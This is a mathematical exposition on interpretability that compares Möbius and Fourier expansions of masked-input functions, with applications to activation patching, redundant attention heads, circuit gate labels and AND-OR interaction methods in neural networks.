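Each polarity has exactly one mask at which all the coded variables equal 0, called the *reference state*. The constant Möbius term is the output at that mask, and the other coefficients describe how the output changes as inputs move away from it. In the usual coding, every input is masked in the reference state. If we flip the coding of every input, every input is kept. In a mixed polarity, the reference state keeps the flipped inputs and masks the others.

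Let N be the set of all inputs, and let J(S) be the Möbius coefficient measured from the state that keeps everything:

$$J(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}f(N\setminus T).$$

For a single input, J({i}) is f(N∖{i}) − f(N), the change in the output when we mask i in an otherwise intact prompt. Substituting $m_i=1-\bar m_i$ for every input in the usual expansion gives J in terms of I:

$$J(S)=(-1)^{|S|}\sum_{R\supseteq S}I(R).$$

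Masking one input changes the output by minus the sum of every Möbius coefficient whose set contains that input. That sum can be zero because the input does nothing or because its coefficients cancel. For an OR of two inputs, each input's coefficients are 1 and −1, which sum to 0.

The same sum over larger sets appears in the Fourier coefficients, with different weights. The earlier conversion formula, multiplied by (−2)^|S|, reads

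$$(-2)^{|S|}F(S)=\sum_{R\supseteq S}\frac{I(R)}{2^{|R|-|S|}}.$$

When the Möbius baseline is the fully masked input, a set R that strictly contains S contributes nothing to the coefficient of S. When the baseline is the input with nothing masked, R contributes I(R) in full, up to an overall sign. In the Fourier basis, the contribution of R halves with each input it has beyond S.

In the invented table for the two review words, the output was 2 with neither word, −1 with only "never", −3 with only "fails" and 6 with both, and the Möbius coefficient of "never" was −3. If masked is coded as one instead of kept, the constant is 6, the coefficient of "never" is −3 − 6 = −9, that of "fails" is −1 − 6 = −7, and that of the pair is still 12. So "never" counts as a negative word when it is added to the fully masked input, but as a strongly positive one when it is removed from the full input, because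 removing it lowers the score by 9.

*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses both reference states at once under other names. It defines an "AND interaction" with the formula for I(S), and an "OR interaction" as minus the alternating sum, over all subsets T of S, of the model's output with T masked. For the same function, the OR interaction of a non-empty set S is −J(S). The two descriptions match because an AND of masked inputs equals 1 minus the OR of the same inputs when kept. The method divides the model's output into two parts, expands one in AND interactions and the other in OR interactions, and uses the division that gives the fewest interactions.

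The number of nonzero coefficients J(S) is again the rank of a table. The table's entry for masks u and v is f(u OR v), where the combined mask keeps an input if either mask does. The combined mask drops all of S exactly when both masks do, so an AND of masked inputs is a function of u times a function of v.

### Two redundant attention heads

The inputs to a mask can also be parts of the network. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text, and several heads sometimes write the same thing. Suppose two heads in the same layer both write the correct answer, and a later component responds equally to one copy or two. Researchers study such heads with two prompts, a clean one that has the answer of interest and a corrupted one that differs just enough to have another. Let $m_i=1$ if head i carries its activation from the clean prompt, and $m_i=0$ if it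 carries its activation from the corrupted prompt. With the output scaled so that 1 is the clean answer and 0 the corrupted one,

$$f=m_1+m_2-m_1m_2.$$

When the expansion starts from the corrupted run, where both heads carry corrupted activations, each head has a coefficient of 1 and the pair has −1. When it starts from the clean run, the function is $1-\bar m_1\bar m_2$, so each head has a coefficient of 0 and the pair again has −1. An analyst would therefore conclude that both heads matter individually when starting from the corrupted run, but that neither does when starting from the clean run.

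In the Fourier basis the function is

$$\tfrac34-\tfrac14x_1-\tfrac14x_2-\tfrac14x_1x_2.$$

All three non-constant terms have size 1/4, whichever state we code as 1. The table gives the coefficients for this function and three others that two components might compute.

| Function | From corrupted run: each head, pair | From clean run: each head, pair | Fourier: each head, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
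| AND: $m_1m_2$ | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | −1/4, 1/4 |
| OR: $m_1+m_2-m_1m_2$ | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −1/4, −1/4 |
| Sum: $m_1+m_2$ | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1/2, 0 |
| XOR: $m_1+m_2-2m_1m_2$ | 1, −2 | 1, −2 | 0, −1/2 |

AND and OR have Fourier coefficients of the same size, so ranking by size can't distinguish them. The pair term is positive for AND and negative for OR, and its sign stays the same if we swap which mask state is coded as one for both heads.

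Redundancy in real models can be partial. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a case from the small language model GPT-2 small. Given a text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and certain "name mover" heads copy the name. If researchers disable one of these heads, a backup head that normally stays out of the task partly takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest treating such a pair as an OR gate, although in a measurement they cite, the backup restored only about 0.7 of what the lost component had contributed.

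If the main head contributes 1, the output is 1 whenever that head works, 0.7 if only the backup works, and 0 if neither does. Expanding from the state where both are disabled gives coefficients of 1 for the main head, 0.7 for the backup and −0.7 for the pair. Expanding from the intact state gives −0.3 for the main head, 0 for the backup and −0.7 for the pair. Disabling the main head alone therefore lowers the output by less than a third of what the head contributes, and disabling the backup alone has no effect. The Fourier coefficients are −0.325 for the main head and −0.175 for both the backup and the pair, so none of the three is close to zero.

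### Denoising and noising

Activation patching is the standard way to run such experiments. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves some of its internal activations, and pastes them over the corresponding activations during a run on another prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and the researcher observes how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change.

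In *denoising*, the researcher pastes clean activations into the corrupted run and checks whether the clean behaviour returns. In *noising*, the researcher pastes corrupted activations into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore the behaviour and noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain it, and they warn that the two are "not just symmetric mirrors of each other".

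Denoising one component i measures f({i}) − f(∅), which is the Möbius coefficient I({i}). Noising it measures f(N∖{i}) − f(N), which is J({i}). Each sweep over single components therefore gives the first-order coefficients from one of the two reference states. By the formula for J, the two sweeps differ by more than sign whenever larger interactions do not cancel. A plain sum of separate effects has no larger interactions, so the sweeps differ only in sign.

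Changing one component at a time can miss an interaction entirely. From any reference state, the smallest sets with nonzero coefficients are the smallest sets of changes that alter the output. If no proper subset of S alters it, the coefficient of S is the output after changing all of S minus the output at the reference. For five fully redundant heads, the clean-run expansion therefore has no term below order five except the constant. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form about 481 million groups of five. From the corrupted run, restoring one head at a time would find all five in 144 runs. For an AND of five heads, the clean run is the better starting point.

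If the structure isn't known in advance, both sweeps can be done in 2n + 2 runs for n components, including the two unpatched runs. Components that restore the behaviour alone but do not break it alone suggest redundancy, and a Möbius expansion should then start from the clean run.

Treating the two directions as one function read from opposite ends is only safe for components that do not feed into each other. Heimersheim and Nanda's own example has three components, where A and B feed C, and only C feeds the output. If C computes A AND B, noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, but denoising restores it only for C. If C computes A OR B, denoising any of the three restores the behaviour, but noising breaks it only for C. (Their description of the OR case prints "denoising" twice where the argument needs "noising".)

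Component C appears in all four lists because it lies downstream of the others. In the denoising experiment, a researcher pastes C's saved clean output into the corrupted run, and the answer returns even though A and B are still corrupted. In the noising experiment, the researcher corrupts A and B but leaves C alone, so C recomputes its output from corrupted inputs and the answer is lost. The mask that keeps only C therefore has the value 1 in the first experiment and 0 in the second. When C computes A AND B, denoising measures "C, or both A and B", while noising measures "A and B and C". No change of polarity turns one of these functions into the other.

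This matters for backup heads, which respond when an earlier head fails. A backup head doesn't contribute to the task in the clean run, so its saved clean activation contains little of the answer, and pasting that activation into a corrupted run should restore little. The 0.7 figure applies when the main head fails and the backup can respond. The OR gate fits best when the redundant components work in parallel and are all active in the clean run.

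### Gates in language-model circuits

A *circuit* is a set of connections inside a model that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on some task. Researchers usually search for circuits by noising, so they tend to miss redundant connections. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the difference between noising and denoising to sort connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates. An ADDER gate sums separate contributions.

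They run the same search method twice, once by noising and once by denoising, with the same number of connections each time. They label a connection AND if only the noising circuit includes it, OR if only the denoising circuit includes it, and ADDER if both do. In the notation above, this compares J({i}) with I({i}) for each connection into a component. This works because, as the table for two heads shows, an AND has zero singles from the corrupted run, an OR has zero singles from the clean run, and a sum has nonzero singles from both.

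In the table, each input to an XOR has a single effect of size 1 in both directions, so the rule would mislabel the XOR as an ADDER. The main head in the backup example has effects of 1 and 0.3, so the rule would label it an OR or an ADDER depending on the cutoff.

To check the rule, Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two constant-output heads and applied a function to the sum x of the outputs to compute a known gate. For example, with outputs of 1 each, max(0, x − 1) gives an AND, and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) gives an OR. They then ran three search methods on the model. Under noising, all three found both heads of the AND and the ADDER. On the OR, two of them found one head, and the third found none.

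The methods give different results because they handle the reference state differently. EAP uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while all others stay clean. In that fixed reference state, corrupting either head of an OR alone has no effect. ACDC, a greedy search, tests connections one at a time and permanently removes those with little effect. Once it removes one head of an OR, that head stays corrupted in the reference state, so the second head has its full effect. Which head survives depends on the search order. EdgePruning, which learns a mask for all connections together, also keeps one of the two heads, depending on the mask's initialization. Under denoising, the results for AND and OR swap.

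On GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues tested the labels on the name-prediction task. For each receiving component, they removed one or two connections of the same type, repeated this 30 times, and measured the KL divergence, which is how far the model's output distribution had moved. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did significantly more than removing one. This test is more informative than the labels alone because it compares the effects of one and two removals from the clean run, so its results reflect the pair coefficient. It would also expose an XOR, since removing both inputs would undo the damage from removing one. However, KL divergence doesn't grow in proportion to changes in the model's scores, so the ADDER result supports separate contributions but doesn't show that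 they add exactly.

Chen and colleagues also compared noising circuits with combined circuits, built from both noising and denoising, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections and on three tasks. Removing a combined circuit from the model damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the gap was largest for EAP. We would expect this if the model has redundant paths, because removing a circuit that contains only one of two such paths leaves the other in place. When the circuits ran alone, denoising circuits did worst, while combined and noising circuits did about equally well for ACDC and EdgePruning. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show directly that their circuits are better, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

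Redundancy should also make noising searches unstable, since the choice between two equivalent paths is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues used different random seeds to find 30 circuits for each setting, then counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. The table shows how many more connections differed between noising circuits than between combined ones on the name-prediction task.

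| Connections in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The pattern fits the explanation, because EAP makes no arbitrary choice between redundant connections. But the combined EdgePruning circuit comes from averaging two separately learned masks, and averaging alone reduces random variation, so redundancy may not explain the whole difference in that column.

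In the name-prediction circuit, AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues a pattern seen earlier in the text, needed both a head that attends to the previous word and a head that detects repeated words. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. OR gates also spanned the shortest distances between layers, while ADDER gates spanned the longest and contributed most to the output.

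The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER connections depend on the search method. ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of each. EAP and EdgePruning gave far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning gave few AND connections too, because it evaluates connections one at a time and a gate with two inputs divides its effect between them. The labels also depend on the assumption that the noising and denoising circuits should be equally large. When Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 connections with a much smaller denoising circuit, many ADDER connections were labelled AND, and with a much larger one, many were labelled OR. So their figures do not establish how much of a language model's computation is AND-like or OR-like.

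Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) later used the same gates in *Navigating by Old Maps*, which tracked circuits in the larger models Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during fine-tuning. They wanted to count conflicts between the circuits for different tasks. Counting shared components would be misleading because a task may need only one of several redundant components, so they translated the circuits into logical clauses and used a solver to find the smallest group of clauses that could not all be true. They also found that circuits changed during training even for tasks the model had already mastered, and that attention components changed more than the feed-forward layers. Gate labels for a circuit therefore describe the model at one point in its training.

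### The mask notation in SPEX

SPEX itself is inconsistent about how masks are coded. In the preprint, Kang and colleagues first let S be the set of inputs they mask, so that S = {3} stands for the review with "never" masked. They then write f(S) = f(m) with S = {i : m_i = 1}, which makes 1 mean "masked". Two sentences later, they say the model runs with input i masked if m_i = 0, which makes 1 mean "kept". Their July 2025 poster at ICML, where the paper was published, gives only the definition in which 1 means "masked", but its formula for one of the test scores is correct only if 1 means "kept".

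By the polarity rule, the choice of coding doesn't affect most of the reported results. SPEX finds the same sets under either coding, with the same coefficient magnitudes and the same ranking by magnitude. The faithfulness R², the share of the output's variance that the approximation reproduces, is also the same, because recoding only relabels the masks. The recovery rate, which compares the highest-ranked sets with sentences that people had marked as relevant, doesn't change either, because it depends only on the sets and their ranking.

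The removal score depends on the coding. It is |f(1) − f(m*)|/|f(1)|, where 1 is the mask of all ones and m* is the mask with r zeros for which the approximation predicts the largest change. If a one means "kept", f(1) is the output for the intact prompt, and the score measures the effect of removing r inputs (noising). If a one means "masked", f(1) is the output for the fully masked prompt, and the score measures the effect of restoring r inputs (denoising). For the invented review table with r = 1, the score is |6 − (−3)|/6 = 1.5 under the first coding and |2 − (−3)|/2 = 2.5 under the second. For two redundant inputs, it is 0 under the first and undefined under the second, because f(1) = 0. Kang and colleagues describe the score as a test of removal, so they must mean the first coding.

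The signs of odd-order coefficients also depend on the coding. The poster illustrates a fitted function for the review with seven terms, labelled as a Fourier approximation:

- single words: "never" −0.45, "fails" −0.61, "to" −0.01, "impress" +0.37
- pairs: "never" and "fails" +0.70, "never" and "impress" −0.53
- triple: "never", "fails" and "impress" +0.97

According to the poster, masking "never" changes the score from positive to negative, which can be used to check the coding. If 1 means "masked", the seven terms sum to 0.44 for the intact review and −0.94 with "never" masked, a fall of 1.38. If 1 means "kept", they sum to −0.10 and 0.60, a rise of 0.70. A constant term would not affect either difference, though other small terms could. Based on these seven terms, the illustration fits "masked" as 1, while the removal score requires "kept" as 1.

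If "kept" were coded as 1, the coefficients for "never", "fails" and the triple would be +0.45, +0.61 and −0.97, and the pair coefficients would not change. In that coding, the average effect of adding a word is −2 times its Fourier coefficient, so "never" and "fails" lower the score on average. An analyst who assumed the printed signs already used that coding would conclude that both words raise it.

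The same mistake has a larger effect after conversion to the Möbius basis. The formula for I(S) is correct only when 1 means "kept". If the odd-order signs are reversed, the formula instead gives J(S), the coefficients measured from the intact prompt. For two redundant inputs, the converted list would then contain no single-input terms, although the correct list has two of size 1.

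## Mixed logic and larger sets of basis functions

Pure ANDs, ORs and parities are extreme cases. Rules with conditions, exceptions or votes fall between them, and for the smallest such rules the two bases need about the same number of terms. The selector "if a then b else c" outputs b when the mask keeps a, and c when it drops a. In the mask entries it is

$$ab+(1-a)c=ab+c-ac,$$

which has three Möbius terms. In parities it has five:

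$$\tfrac12-\tfrac14x_b-\tfrac14x_c+\tfrac14x_ax_b-\tfrac14x_ax_c.$$

Neither expansion has a term for a alone, although a decides which of the other two inputs affects the output. The Fourier expansion treats b and c alike. The Möbius expansion has a term for c alone but none for b alone, because its reference state masks a, and only c affects the output when a is masked.

With larger branches, the two bases need very different numbers of terms. If b and c are each replaced by an AND of k inputs, the selector still has three Möbius terms but has 4·2^k − 3 Fourier terms, which is 125 for k = 5. If they are each replaced by a parity of k inputs, it has four Fourier terms and 3·2^k − 2 Möbius terms, which is 94 for k = 5. So the logic inside the branches determines which basis needs fewer terms, and the selector itself needs only a few in either.

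The majority of three inputs has four Möbius terms and five Fourier terms:

$$ab+ac+bc-2abc=\tfrac12-\tfrac14(x_a+x_b+x_c)+\tfrac14x_ax_bx_c.$$

The two lists share only the triple.

Majority is one of the threshold functions "at least t of n inputs are kept", whose Möbius expansion has one term for every set of t or more inputs. When t is close to n, there are few terms. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the case t = n − 1, which has n + 1 terms. With ten inputs, this function has 11 Möbius terms, while all 1,024 of its Fourier coefficients are nonzero. A majority vote among many inputs has many terms in both bases. For odd n it has 2^(n−1) Möbius terms and 2^(n−1) + 1 Fourier terms, so a majority of eleven has 1,024 Möbius terms and 1,025 Fourier terms.

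### Decision trees

A decision tree checks one input at a time, branches on whether the mask keeps that input, and outputs the value at the leaf it reaches. Each path corresponds to a product with a factor $m_i$ for each kept input and $1-m_i$ for each masked input along the path. The function is the sum of these products, weighted by the leaf values.

If a path has d conditions, q of which require a feature to be masked, its product has 2^q Möbius terms, because only the factors for masked features need multiplying out, and 2^d Fourier terms, because every factor does. A tree with L nonzero leaves, depth at most d and at most q masked features on any path therefore has at most L·2^q Möbius terms and at most L·2^d Fourier terms. With 20 nonzero leaves, depth 10 and two masked features per path, the bounds are 80 and 20,480.

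The selector is a tree with two nonzero leaves. The path "a kept, b kept" gives one Möbius term and the path "a masked, c kept" gives two, so the exact count is three. The Fourier bound is 4 + 4 = 8, but the true count is five because the two constants merge into one and the two terms for a cancel.

Cancellation can make the Fourier bound far larger than the actual number of terms. A tree for the parity of ten inputs must check all ten on every path, so it has 1,024 leaves and a bound of about a million Fourier terms, but parity is a single Fourier term. The absolute values of a tree's Fourier coefficients still sum to at most the number of leaves times the largest absolute leaf value, because those of each path's product sum to 1. So even if a small, deep tree has thousands of Fourier terms, most of them must be tiny.

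Flipping an input's polarity helps when the input is mostly negated throughout the tree. It doesn't help the selector, where a is kept on one path and masked on the other. The selector's minimum over all eight codings is three terms.

### Substitutes and complements

For goods that replace one another, a good choice of polarity is known in advance. Wendler and colleagues' algorithm for finding k coefficients from few evaluations works in several bases, and each comes from one way of editing a set: removing the items in Q, adding them, or toggling them. Each basis consists of the functions that every such edit only multiplies by a number. Removing Q leaves the AND over S unchanged if Q and S share no items and makes it zero otherwise, so removal gives the Möbius basis, up to signs. Toggling Q multiplies a parity by +1 or −1, which gives the Fourier basis. Adding Q gives ANDs of masked inputs,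 which form the Möbius basis with every polarity flipped, and the coefficients are the J(S) measured from the intact state.

Most of their experiments concern this last basis, and the reason is how it handles a maximum. Suppose three sensors can detect the same leak, with values 5, 3 and 2, and only the best one present counts. The value is a sum of ORs over nested groups:

$$\max=2\,\mathrm{OR}(a)+\mathrm{OR}(a,b)+2\,\mathrm{OR}(a,b,c)=5-2\bar a-\bar a\bar b-2\bar a\bar b\bar c.$$

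That takes four terms, compared with seven in the usual coding, where the coefficient of every non-empty set is plus or minus the smallest value in the set. With 20 sensors that all have different positive values, it takes 21 terms rather than 1,048,575.

Wendler and colleagues apply this to preference functions, which add up the values of individual items and then correct the sum with rows of such maxima. A row for substitutes replaces the sum of its items' values with their maximum, and a row for complements adds the difference between that sum and the maximum. With n items and R rows, a preference function has at most 1 + n + Rn terms in the flipped basis. The function is dense in the Fourier basis if at least one row has values that all differ.

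We can interpret the coefficients by treating each item as covering some of the buyer's needs. Apart from the constant, J(S) is minus the total weight of the needs that every item in S covers and no other item covers. The buyer loses that weight only when she has none of the items in S. For the shopper with the tablet, laptop and pen, the pair of tablet and laptop has J = −2, so they share a need worth 2 that either can meet. The tablet and pen share a need of weight −1, which counts once instead of twice when she has both, so the two together are worth 1 more than the sum of their separate values. Her valuation has five terms in this coding, as many as in the usual one.

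"Complement" is used narrowly here, for rows that give the sum of the kept items' values minus the largest of them. For two items of equal value, this is an AND. Five items that are worthless unless the buyer has all of them instead form a plain AND of five, which takes 32 terms in the flipped basis.

On real data the gap was large. Wendler and colleagues learned functions that score sets of contamination sensors in a water network. For 20 sensors, the flipped basis reproduced the function exactly with 102 terms found from 734 evaluations, while even the 524,288 largest Fourier coefficients left a small error. For 50 sensors, 648 terms from about 10,000 evaluations were exact, while a Fourier method used 16.7 million evaluations to find 9,547 terms and still had a relative error of about 0.01%. Far fewer Fourier terms can come close, however. In the 20-sensor case, the 512 largest coefficients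 gave an error of 0.014%. Since the outputs are never negative, the constant term probably accounts for much of this accuracy. Exact Fourier representations of these functions are dense, but a short list of Fourier terms may still be accurate enough for many purposes.

Their auction experiment, with simulated bidders for 98 goods, shows a smaller difference. For regional bidders, exact reconstruction took an average of 813 coefficients in the flipped basis and 1,779 in the Fourier basis. For national bidders, neither basis gave an exact result, which Wendler and colleagues take as a sign that these bidders have no sparse representation in either.

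### Functions that are dense in every coding

The AND of ten inputs plus the parity of ten other inputs has 1,025 terms in either basis. The Fourier basis uses one term for the parity and 1,024 for the AND, and the Möbius basis does the reverse. No choice of polarity reduces the count. With both ANDs and parities as basis functions, the same sum has only two terms.

A function can also be dense without containing any parity. Take the "all or none" function, which equals 1 if the mask keeps all of k inputs or drops all of them:

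$$\prod_{i}m_i+\prod_{i}(1-m_i).$$

A similar function could arise if a model handles an optional clause well when all or none of it is present, but poorly when only a fragment is. This function is the sum of two products, the AND of the kept inputs and the product of the negated factors. For k = 6, the product of the negated factors has 64 Möbius terms. Adding the AND only raises the coefficient of the full set from 1 to 2, so the sum also has 64 terms. In the Fourier basis, the two products have coefficients of equal size that cancel on sets of odd size and add on sets of even size. That leaves 32 terms, each with a coefficient of 1/32.

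If we flip the polarity of p of the six inputs, the AND of kept inputs has p negated factors and expands into 2^p terms, and the AND of masked inputs has 6 − p negated factors and expands into 2^(6−p) terms. The two expansions share only the full set. For p = 3, each expansion has eight terms, and the full set has coefficient −1 in both, so it doesn't cancel and the total is 8 + 8 − 1 = 15. The total is 19 for p = 2 and 33 for p = 1, so 15 is the fewest terms any choice of polarity gives. If each product could use its own polarity, two terms would be enough.

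The number of terms grows quickly with k. For 20 inputs, the all-or-none function has 1,048,576 Möbius terms in the usual coding, 524,288 Fourier terms, and 2,047 Möbius terms in the best polarity, even though it is a sum of two products.

### Generalized monomials

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call a product of any mix of plain and negated inputs a *generalized monomial*. Each input must be kept, must be masked, or is ignored, so there are 3^n generalized monomials. They include the Möbius basis in all its 2^n polarities, but not the larger parities. The table lists the number of terms for functions from this section and the previous one.

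| Function | Möbius, usual coding | Möbius, best polarity | Fourier | Generalized monomials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if a then b else c | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Majority of three | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| OR of ten | 1,023 | 2 | 1,024 | 2 |
| All or none, six inputs | 64 | 15 | 32 | 2 |

Each path in a decision tree is one generalized monomial, so the number of terms is at most the number of leaves, whatever the depth and however many conditions are negated. Some functions can be written with few generalized monomials but have no small tree. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the Sink function as an example. Its inputs set the direction of every edge between n vertices, and it equals 1 if all the edges at some vertex point towards it. At most one vertex can be such a sink, since the edge between any two vertices points only one way, so the function is a sum of n generalized monomials, one per vertex.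 Any decision tree for it needs a number of leaves exponential in n, even if the tree may choose its questions at random and sometimes err. With six vertices, the function has 15 inputs and six generalized monomials, compared with 157 terms in the Fourier basis.

They also construct a function that no single polarity suits. Two control inputs, s and t, choose what it does with n other inputs. It outputs 0 if the mask drops both controls, 1 if it keeps both, the OR of the others if it keeps only s, and their AND if it keeps only t. With generalized monomials it needs just three terms:

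$$s-s\bar t\prod_i\bar m_i+\bar s\,t\prod_i m_i.$$

A fixed polarity codes each of the n inputs the same way throughout, but the OR and the AND are sparse under opposite codings. For n = 20, the function has at least 1,024 terms in any fixed polarity. Switching an input on never lowers the function's output, so even a monotone function can need mixed coding to be sparse.

The price is that expansions stop being unique. With six inputs there are 729 generalized monomials, but functions of six inputs form a space of only 64 dimensions, so most of the monomials are combinations of others. The OR of two inputs has at least three expansions of two terms:

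$$a+\bar ab,\qquad b+a\bar b,\qquad 1-\bar a\bar b.$$

All three descriptions of the OR are exact and equally short, so counting terms can't determine which one to use. In the first, the answer comes from a, or from b when a is missing. In the second, it comes from b, or from a when b is missing. In the third, it is always present unless both are missing. The OR is symmetric in a and b, but the first two descriptions are not.

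A function has only one list of ANDs and one list of parities, but it can have many lists of generalized monomials, so finding the shortest requires a search. It is unknown in general how much shorter the list can become if small errors are allowed, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that the saving is limited for monotone yes/no functions.

### Splitting the output into ANDs and ORs

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses a smaller mixture of ANDs and ORs, which combines the coding that flips no polarities with the one that flips them all. A function of ten inputs then has 2,048 coefficients for its 1,024 outputs. The all-or-none function can be written briefly as 1 plus the AND of all inputs minus their OR. A rule such as "a is present and b is absent" still takes two terms, because no single AND or OR in the mixture can require some inputs to be present and others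 absent.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, set out the method. They run the network under all 2^n masks and divide each output into two parts,

$$f_{\text{and}}(T)=\tfrac12f(T)+\gamma_T,\qquad f_{\text{or}}(T)=\tfrac12f(T)-\gamma_T,$$

with one free number γ_T for every mask T. The AND coefficients are the I(S) of f_and, and the OR coefficients are the −J(S) of f_or. Every choice of the numbers γ_T gives a list that reproduces all 2^n outputs. To select one, they minimise the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR coefficients. This is the ℓ1 penalty, a standard substitute for counting nonzero terms, which is much harder to minimise directly. The search starts with every γ_T at zero, so that each part gets half of the output. A variant also lets the fitted outputs deviate from the real ones by up to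 5% of the difference between the intact and the fully masked output, which shortens the list further.

Using ANDs and ORs together never requires more terms than using ANDs alone, because the OR part can be zero. But minimizing the ℓ1 penalty doesn't necessarily give the fewest terms. Cheng and colleagues, from the same group, also note that the theorems predicting few interactions in trained networks don't cover ANDs and ORs used together.

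The bigger difficulty is that infinitely many splits fit exactly, so the penalty determines which interactions an analyst reports. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, also from Zhang's group, illustrate this with a function of five inputs, the sum of three ANDs and an OR:

$$x_1x_2x_3+x_2x_3+x_3x_4+(x_4\lor x_5).$$

The $x_i$ are mask entries, and the function as written has four interactions. Replacing the OR with $x_4+x_5-x_4x_5$ gives six interactions, all of them ANDs. Here the penalty at least distinguishes the two lists, since the absolute coefficients sum to 4 in the first and 6 in the second.

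For the selector it doesn't. Because a OR c equals a + c − ac, the same function can be written in two ways:

$$ab+c-ac\;=\;ab+(a\lor c)-a.$$

Both lists have three terms and a penalty of 3. In one, c raises the output, and a and c together lower it. In the other, the presence of either a or c raises the output, and a alone lowers it. Any weighted average of the two lists is also exact and has a penalty of 3.

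No exact list has a penalty below 3. Adding a function's outputs for the kept sets {a,b}, {b,c} and {c}, then subtracting those for {a}, {b} and {a,c}, gives 3 for the selector. The same calculation gives a value between −1 and 1 for any single AND, any single OR and the constant, so the absolute coefficients of an exact list must sum to at least 3. More than one exact list reaches this minimum, so minimising the penalty doesn't determine which interactions even this simple function contains.

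Chen and colleagues checked how much this matters in a real model. They ran the optimisation twice from different starting values, using BERT, one sentence from a sentiment dataset, and the plain ℓ1 penalty. They kept the 100 strongest interactions of each kind from each run, and the two runs had only 21% of them in common. Some of the mismatch may come from weak interactions near the cutoff, but in an example they print, the five strongest interactions also changed between runs.

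They describe the two results as local minima with similar penalties. But the penalty is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions, so it is convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. Either the penalty is flat at its minimum, as for the selector, and the runs ended at different points there, or at least one run stopped before reaching the minimum. In both cases, starting every γ_T at zero would make the list reproducible, but the other lists would be just as exact.

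### Replies from Zhang's group

The group's original defence is that the simplest exact explanation is usually the most faithful. Chen and colleagues accept sparsity as a goal but argue that it isn't enough, and propose preferring interactions that different networks share. They extract lists of interactions simultaneously from several networks trained on the same task. For each set of inputs, the new penalty counts only the largest absolute coefficient among the networks, so once one network has a strong interaction on that set, the others can have it too with little added penalty. A smaller penalty on all coefficients keeps the optimisation from shifting effects into the uncounted ones. They also assume that well-trained networks divide their outputs in similar ways, so each network's γ_T is a common value plus a bounded deviation.

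The tests used pairs of networks: two sizes of BERT, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and two image classifiers. The lists of interactions overlapped more between networks than under the old penalty, but were slightly less sparse. Networks shared interactions among few inputs more often than interactions among many.

The greater overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because the new penalty directly rewards it. Each network has infinitely many exact lists, and the optimisation searches for a similar pair, one from each network. This is a reasonable convention for comparing networks, but finding such a pair doesn't show that the shared terms describe either network's computation better than the terms they replaced. The list for one BERT model also now depends on which model it was paired with.

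Later work has kept using the single-network penalty. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both minimise the same sum of absolute AND and OR coefficients over γ_T. The second paper studies how deleting some of a network's parameters changes its interactions. It calls an interaction preserved if the lists before and after pruning both contain it with the same sign, and removed otherwise. In two image classifiers, light pruning mostly removed interactions among four or more inputs and hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy fell once pruning began to remove interactions among one to three inputs.

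For the selector's two lists, this definition would count the interaction ab as preserved and the other two as removed, although the function is identical. It is unclear how often this happens between a network and its pruned copy, since a small change to the outputs and the same starting point may well lead to a similar split. But given the 21% overlap for a single unchanged BERT model, a "removed" label needs a baseline from two extractions of the same network with different starting values. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* needs the same baseline, because it treats interactions found in only one of two language models as patterns specific to that model.

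Li and colleagues also observe that about half of the effects among many inputs are positive and half negative, so they largely cancel, and they compare these interactions to noise. Some of the cancelling terms could instead be pieces of a mixed-logic rule. For example, a rule that requires two inputs to be present and three others to be absent expands into eight ANDs, four positive and four negative, and it can't be written as a single OR term either. Generalized monomials would be one way to test this.

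## How mask probabilities, fillers and output scales change the count

In the examples so far, the outputs were fixed and only the basis functions changed. With a real model, the researcher also chooses how often to mask each input, what to put in its place, what counts as one input, and which number to read from the model. Any of these choices can change the number of terms.

### Bases between Möbius and Fourier

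The Möbius and Fourier bases belong to one family. Pick a number p between 0 and 1 and expand f in products of the factors $m_i-p$:

$$f(m)=\sum_S c_p(S)\prod_{i\in S}(m_i-p).$$

At p = 0 the products are ANDs, so c_0(S) = I(S). At p = 1/2 each factor equals $-x_i/2$, so the product is a parity multiplied by (−1/2)^|S| and the coefficient is (−2)^|S| F(S). At p = 1 each factor equals $-\bar m_i$, which gives the Möbius basis measured from the unmasked input, with coefficients (−1)^|S| J(S).

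Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, studied this family in game theory, where p is the probability that a player joins a coalition. They obtain every coefficient from the Möbius coefficients:

$$c_p(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}p^{|T|-|S|}\,I(T).$$

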